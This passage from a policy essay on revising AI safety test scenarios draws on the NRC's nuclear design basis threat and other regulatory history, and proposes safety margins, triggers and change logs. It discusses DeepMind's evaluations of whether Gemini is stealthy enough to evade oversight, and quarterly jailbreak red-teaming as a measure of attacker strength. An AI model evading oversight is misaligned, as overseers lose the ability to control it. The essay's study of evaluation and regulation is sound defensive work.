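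The reviewers also doubted that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though nobody had hidden anything. Their other main example was the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million after faulty software sent out millions of orders in 45 minutes. That loss is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold, so CrowdStrike is a much stronger example. Both were accidents, but they show how much damage a single change can do once it gets past ordinary checks.

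The reviewers thought DeepMind's tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini wasn't exceptionally stealthy in the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked such stealth in real use.

Some of this criticism may be too demanding. The reviewers applied the standard for deciding whether to deploy a system, which a research paper doesn't have to meet. They also had no access to unpublished analysis that might have answered some of their questions. Still, the first, second and last steps of the selection procedure should prevent several of the gaps they found. Those steps would have required DeepMind to name the decision, define the harm, and state which kinds of misuse and accident it was leaving to someone else.

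Barrett and colleagues recommend that outside reviewers analyse the dangers themselves before reading the developer's analysis, so that it doesn't limit which dangers they consider. They also want developers to disclose when confidential evidence exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers under controlled conditions.

One round of their review took about four person-months, which is slow for companies that release new models several times a year. But reviewers don't need a finished model to examine a list of harms and attackers, so they could challenge the scenarios during training and review only the test results in the weeks before release.

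## When and how should required scenarios be revised?

Even well-chosen scenarios go out of date, because attackers get better tools and think of new methods. The NRC has dealt with this problem for nearly half a century. The dates of its revisions are public, though most of the details are secret.

### How the nuclear threat has changed

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a design basis threat in its regulations since 1979. According to GAO, the NRC expanded it after two incidents in 1993, when terrorists bombed the World Trade Center and an intruder drove a vehicle into a nuclear plant site. Plants then had to prepare for a vehicle full of explosives.

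The next revision followed the attacks of September 11, 2001. The dates below come from GAO and from Holt and Andrews.

| Date | Step | Months after the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| February 25, 2002 | The NRC orders interim security measures | 5 |
| January 7, 2003 | It tightens access to plants | 16 |
| April 29, 2003 | It orders plants to prepare for stronger attackers | 20 |
| April 29, 2004 | Plants must submit new security plans | 32 |
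| October 29, 2004 | Plants must have the new defences in place | 38 |
| March 19, 2007 | The NRC publishes the final rule | 66 |

So plants had more than three years before they had to be ready for the stronger attackers. Testing took even longer, and by September 2006 the NRC had held mock attacks at 40 of the 65 sites.

Some of this delay was unavoidable because plants had to hire and train guards and build barriers. The interim measures gave some protection while this happened. The NRC consulted the industry early to save time, which led to the dispute over the industry's influence.

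The 2007 rule mostly turned the 2003 orders into a public regulation, though GAO lists cyber attacks among the rule's additions. In 2005, Congress had told the NRC to write the rule and to consider 12 factors, including attacks from the air, help from several employees and long-lasting fires, but it left the conclusions to the NRC. This is a good way for an outside body to prompt a revision, because the regulator can't ignore an awkward subject but its analysts still estimate the threat.

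AI regulators could issue a temporary order, which can take effect quickly, and then consult the public before making it permanent.

### The case for leaving a scenario alone

When the commissioners approved the 2003 threat, they told their staff to keep assessing attackers' capabilities. But they also said they expected a period of "regulatory stability", with no major changes to the security rules, so that plants could adjust.

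Limiting how often plants must prepare for a new threat is reasonable. A plant that has just built barriers against one size of bomb shouldn't have to rebuild them the following year, and guards who keep learning new plans may not learn any of them well. However, attackers don't have to wait until the plants are ready, and analysts may hesitate to report a bigger threat if they know their superiors don't want one.

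The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) staff reviewed the threat twice a year at that time. By March 2020, when the NRC last updated its *Threat Assessment* page, the staff wrote a review every 12 months and had to alert the commissioners at once if new information cast doubt on the design basis threat. Frequent reviews don't necessarily lead to frequent revisions. GAO counted only two revisions between the late 1970s and 2006 that responded to changes in the threat, and both came after attacks in the United States.

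Financial regulation has a clear example of a scenario that stayed the same for too long. Before 2008, a US regulator used a stress test to decide whether Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that backed a large share of American mortgages, had enough capital to survive a severe downturn. Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, found that the regulator never updated the test's statistical model while the test was in force, although the mortgage market was changing. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. It therefore greatly underestimated the companies' losses, and the government had to take over both in September 2008.

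### What the NRC is considering now

The NRC may soon revise its design basis threat again. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the agency to rewrite its regulations and make its security rules less burdensome and responsive to "credible risks". That October, the industry's lobby group, NEI, sent the NRC a non-public letter recommending changes to the threat. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) lists 13 people from the NRC and 16 from NEI, plant owners and other companies who met to discuss it.

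The staff held another closed meeting in June, with industry and government representatives, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Closed Meeting with Cleared Stakeholders to Discuss the NRC Design-Basis Threat* (2026). The commissioners then scheduled their own closed meeting for August 26. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Full Written Explanation* (2026) lists the subject of that meeting as "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat". Outsiders can't tell whether the changes would raise or lower the threat.

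Recent drone sightings are one argument for raising it. Moltzen (2026), in *NRC Records*, counts 67 reports of drones over or near American nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026. Five drones came within 100 feet of the reactor at one plant in Louisiana. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's log, another hovered over the cooling water intake at the Dresden plant in Illinois in December 2025. Plants already have to protect these intakes from waterborne bombs.

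According to Lyman (2026), in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, the NRC has never required nuclear plants to defend against drones. The 67 reports of drone sightings in about two years seem enough to justify a formal review, even though they don't prove that anyone was planning an attack and some of the pilots may have been hobbyists.

The NRC has followed part of GAO's advice to keep its analysts apart from the industry. A policy branch, not the threat assessment branch, wrote up the February meeting. But nobody has published the date of the first assessment, so outsiders can't check whether the analysts finished it before hearing what the industry wanted.

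### How long a safety margin lasts

A regulator can allow for future attackers by requiring a system to withstand more than today's attackers can do. Suppose attackers can currently put the equivalent of 10 hours of expert work into breaking a chatbot's safeguards, and the regulator requires the chatbot to withstand 40 hours. The margin, *m*, is 40/10 = 4.

If attackers' strength doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*T*) in *t* months. The margin is gone when that factor reaches *m*, which happens after

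*T* × log₂(*m*)

months. With a doubling time of six months, a fourfold margin lasts 6 × 2 = 12 months. To make it last two years, the regulator would need a sixteenfold margin, or 160 hours. Every extra six months doubles the requirement, so frequent revision is usually cheaper than a very large margin.

The best measurements of *T* are for hacking. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that leading models complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, it had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then performed well above even the faster trend. AISI warns that its curve isn't a prediction.

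Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit a flaw in software. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If attackers gained a seven-month jump all at once, a margin that should have lasted a year would last only five months, and a 13-month jump would eliminate it as soon as they got the model.

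The jump was much less clear for finding flaws. In May, 21 notable organisations had 262% more serious flaws on record than the 2025 baseline, but companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for them. The maintainers of curl learned of only one minor flaw from Mythos Preview, though their software was already heavily checked and other AI tools had searched it. A scenario in which the attacker exploits a known flaw may therefore need revising sooner than one in which the attacker must find a new flaw.

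The formula depends on several assumptions:

- One number can describe an attacker's strength.
- That strength grows at a steady rate.
- The developer doesn't improve the safeguards in the meantime.
- Attackers can use the models that the researchers measured.
- A model that completes tasks twice as long makes its user twice as strong.

The last assumption is probably the weakest, and none of these measurements covers biological weapons or jailbreaks. The fourth assumption is often false at first. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, and open-weight models lag months behind the best closed ones. That delay gives regulators a warning, because today's closed models show roughly what attackers will be able to download later.

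Developers also need time to comply with a new requirement. If the regulator revises it every *R* months and developers have *C* months to comply, the old requirement has to last for *R* + *C* months. The margin it needs is

2^((*R* + *C*)/*T*)

The table gives this margin for three doubling times. The last row uses the time from the September 11 attacks to the plants' compliance deadline.

| Time the requirement must last | *T* = 8 months | *T* = 6 months | *T* = 4.7 months |
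|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months (revised every 6, with 3 to comply) | 2.2 times | 2.8 times | 3.8 times |
| 15 months (revised every 12, with 3 to comply) | 3.7 times | 5.7 times | 9.1 times |
| 27 months (revised every 24, with 3 to comply) | 10 times | 23 times | 54 times |
| 37.6 months (the NRC after 2001) | 26 times | 77 times | 256 times |

A regulator could plausibly require a threefold or fourfold margin, but hardly a 77-fold one, so revising scenarios at the NRC's pace after 2001 would be far too slow for AI.

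### Fixed dates

Current AI rules mostly set fixed schedules for review. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers must reassess their frameworks at least every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think the frameworks have become inadequate. They must also update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. California requires a yearly review of each large developer's framework, and OpenAI promises one in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months.

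If reviews have a fixed date, everyone can plan for them, and nobody has to admit that something has gone wrong before one can begin. But a yearly review needs a ninefold margin at AISI's faster rate, and developers can complete every review without making any requirement stricter.

In June 2026, the NRC proposed letting plants time reviews of their security programmes according to risk, instead of requiring a review every 24 months. This could save work at plants where little has changed. But the reviews are supposed to find new risks, and somebody would have to notice a new risk first to know that a review was needed.

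### Triggers

A trigger is an event that starts a revision regardless of the date. Incidents are the most obvious kind, and they persuade people to act, as the revisions after 1993 and 2001 show, but by then somebody may already have suffered the harm.

The release of a more capable model is a better trigger for revision because it can come before the harm. A new use for an old technology can also prompt revision before harm occurs. The NRC's rules for one category of moderately sensitive nuclear material date from 1979. Studies after the September 11 attacks identified dangers that the rules didn't cover, but only research reactors held licences for this category, and the NRC dealt with them individually. It proposed new rules this year because developers want to use this material as fuel in new types of reactor. The Union of Concerned Scientists opposes most of the June proposal but welcomed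 the new rules for this category.

Failed tests can also trigger a revision, but a regulator may drop the test instead. Lyman describes an earlier programme of mock attacks in which 27 of 57 nuclear plants had failed by 1998. The industry lobbied against the programme and the NRC ended it that summer, then restored it after staff took their concerns to the press. Lyman has campaigned on this issue for decades, so his account isn't neutral. Even so, the rule should state in advance what happens after a failure.

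Triggers work best when they leave little room for dispute. An evaluator could keep one old chatbot and its safeguards unchanged and have a red team attack it every three months with the latest tools. If breaking it took 20 hours in January and 10 in July, attackers would have become about twice as strong, and the regulator would have to begin a revision within 30 days. These tests would also measure *T* directly for jailbreaks, which the hacking benchmarks don't do.

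### Automatic tightening

A regulator could instead write the increase into the rule. A 40-hour requirement that doubles every six months would rise to 80 hours after six months and 160 after a year. Anyone who wanted a slower increase would have to argue for it openly.

The rate is hard to choose. In a year, 40 hours would grow to 113 if the doubling time were eight months, and to 235 if it were 4.7 months. AISI's estimate moved between those two values in a single winter, so a rule that fixed either one could soon be badly wrong.

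It is simpler to keep the hours fixed and update the attacker's tools. The rule could require a system to withstand 40 hours of attack by an expert using the best AI tools a real attacker could obtain on the day of the test. The test would then become harder as the tools improved, and no one would have to forecast how fast. Results from different years would no longer be directly comparable, but the unchanged chatbot could serve as a common reference.

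No single rule for revising the scenarios is enough. A reasonable combination for AI would be to revise them at least every six months, revise them sooner if a measured trigger occurs, and test with current tools. The six-month limit matters even if the triggers are good, because nobody can write a trigger for a kind of attack that nobody has imagined.

### Systems already in use

A stricter test for new models does not make older models that have already passed any safer. If an older chatbot can still help with an attack and has weaker safeguards, attackers will use it. Stelling and colleagues point out that safeguards may need updating even when the model stays the same, because new attack methods appear.

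The NRC applied the threat it defined in 2003 to every operating plant, at great expense to the owners. Rebuilding old structures is so slow that it can be better to change something else, as Japan did when it tightened petrol sales after the Kyoto Animation fire. That change affected existing buildings as much as new ones.

Developers can update a chatbot they host much faster than owners can rebuild a power plant. In June, Anthropic trained a new filter for Claude Fable 5 in less than three weeks, whereas the plants had 18 months to prepare for the new threat. A regulator could therefore apply new requirements to all hosted models after a month or two. A developer that missed the deadline could switch off the dangerous capability, or limit it to customers whose identity it had checked, and keep the rest of the service running.

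None of this works for open-weight models. Their safeguards would need enough margin for the model's whole useful life. If the model is useful for three years and attackers' strength doubles every six months, the margin must be a factor of 2⁶ = 64. That is unrealistic, so evaluators should assume the safeguards will fail and ask whether the model would be acceptable without them.

### Who may lower a requirement?

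Regulators should lower some requirements. A scenario may describe an attack that no longer works because everyone has fixed the flaw, or one that a new outside defence has made much less dangerous. If regulators could only add requirements, developers would eventually spend money on obsolete tests.

Developers gain immediately from an easier requirement, while the people the requirement protects may never hear about the change. Requirements should therefore be easier to raise than to lower. The evaluators who run the tests could be allowed to raise a requirement for 90 days, after which the increase would lapse unless the regulator confirmed it. Developers could ask for a requirement to be lowered, but only the regulator could lower it, after publishing its reasons and inviting objections.

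If a requirement is lowered, the change should apply only to systems whose testing begins afterward. Otherwise a developer whose model has just failed could lobby for an easier test and pass without improving the model.

These rules have to cover every part of a scenario, because a regulator can make a test easier without changing the attackers. The NRC's June proposal keeps the design basis threat as the standard but changes what counts as a successful defence. At present, guards must prevent significant damage to the reactor core and sabotage of the spent fuel. Under the proposal, plants could instead show that any release of radiation would stay below set doses.

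Lyman objects that terrorists could then cause a meltdown as severe as the one at Three Mile Island in 1979 without the NRC counting it as sabotage. The NRC's reason for the change is that some new reactors have no conventional core to protect. That is a good reason to use a different criterion for those reactors, but not to offer it to existing plants, which have conventional cores.

The June proposal would also let plants rely partly on outside forces for their defence, or entirely on them with the commissioners' approval. Plants have not been allowed to count on the police in defending against the design basis threat, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) explained in an earlier proposal. Under the change, a plant could pass with fewer guards of its own, although the attackers would be as strong as before.

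### A record that exposes convenient changes

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without a clear justification. They argue that unless companies log their changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. The EU's Code requires developers to log how and why they changed their frameworks, and California requires them to publish a justification within 30 days of a major change.

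A list of reasons isn't enough, though. Anthropic published its reasons when it excluded more insiders from its security standard in 2025, but outsiders still can't tell whether it needed the change in order to pass. The record should also include the test results that people knew about when they made the decision. Here is an invented example:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Old requirement | Withstand 40 hours of expert attack |
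| New requirement | Withstand 25 hours |
| Unchanged | The attacker's aim, skill, tools and access, and the pass criterion |
| Reason | New identity checks stop most attackers from opening a second account |
| New evidence | A trial of the checks, finished on March 3 |
| Who asked for the change | The developer of chatbot A, on March 10 |
| Who decided | The regulator, on April 20 |
| Results known on April 20 | Chatbot A withstood 30 hours, chatbot B 70 |
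| Systems that pass only under the new requirement | Chatbot A |

The last row is the most important. To fill it in, the evaluator must judge every current system by both the old requirement and the new one. In the example, a reader learns that chatbot A needed the change and that its developer had asked for it. The identity checks may still be a good reason for the change, and their trial ended a week before the request. But the regulator now has to explain why the checks are worth 15 hours of resistance.

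Some results will have to stay secret, as they do for nuclear plants. In those cases, the evaluator could give a sealed, dated copy to an independent auditor, who would publish only the number of systems that would have failed without the change.

The auditor should also compare each version with the first one, since five cuts of 10% would leave only 59% of the original requirement.
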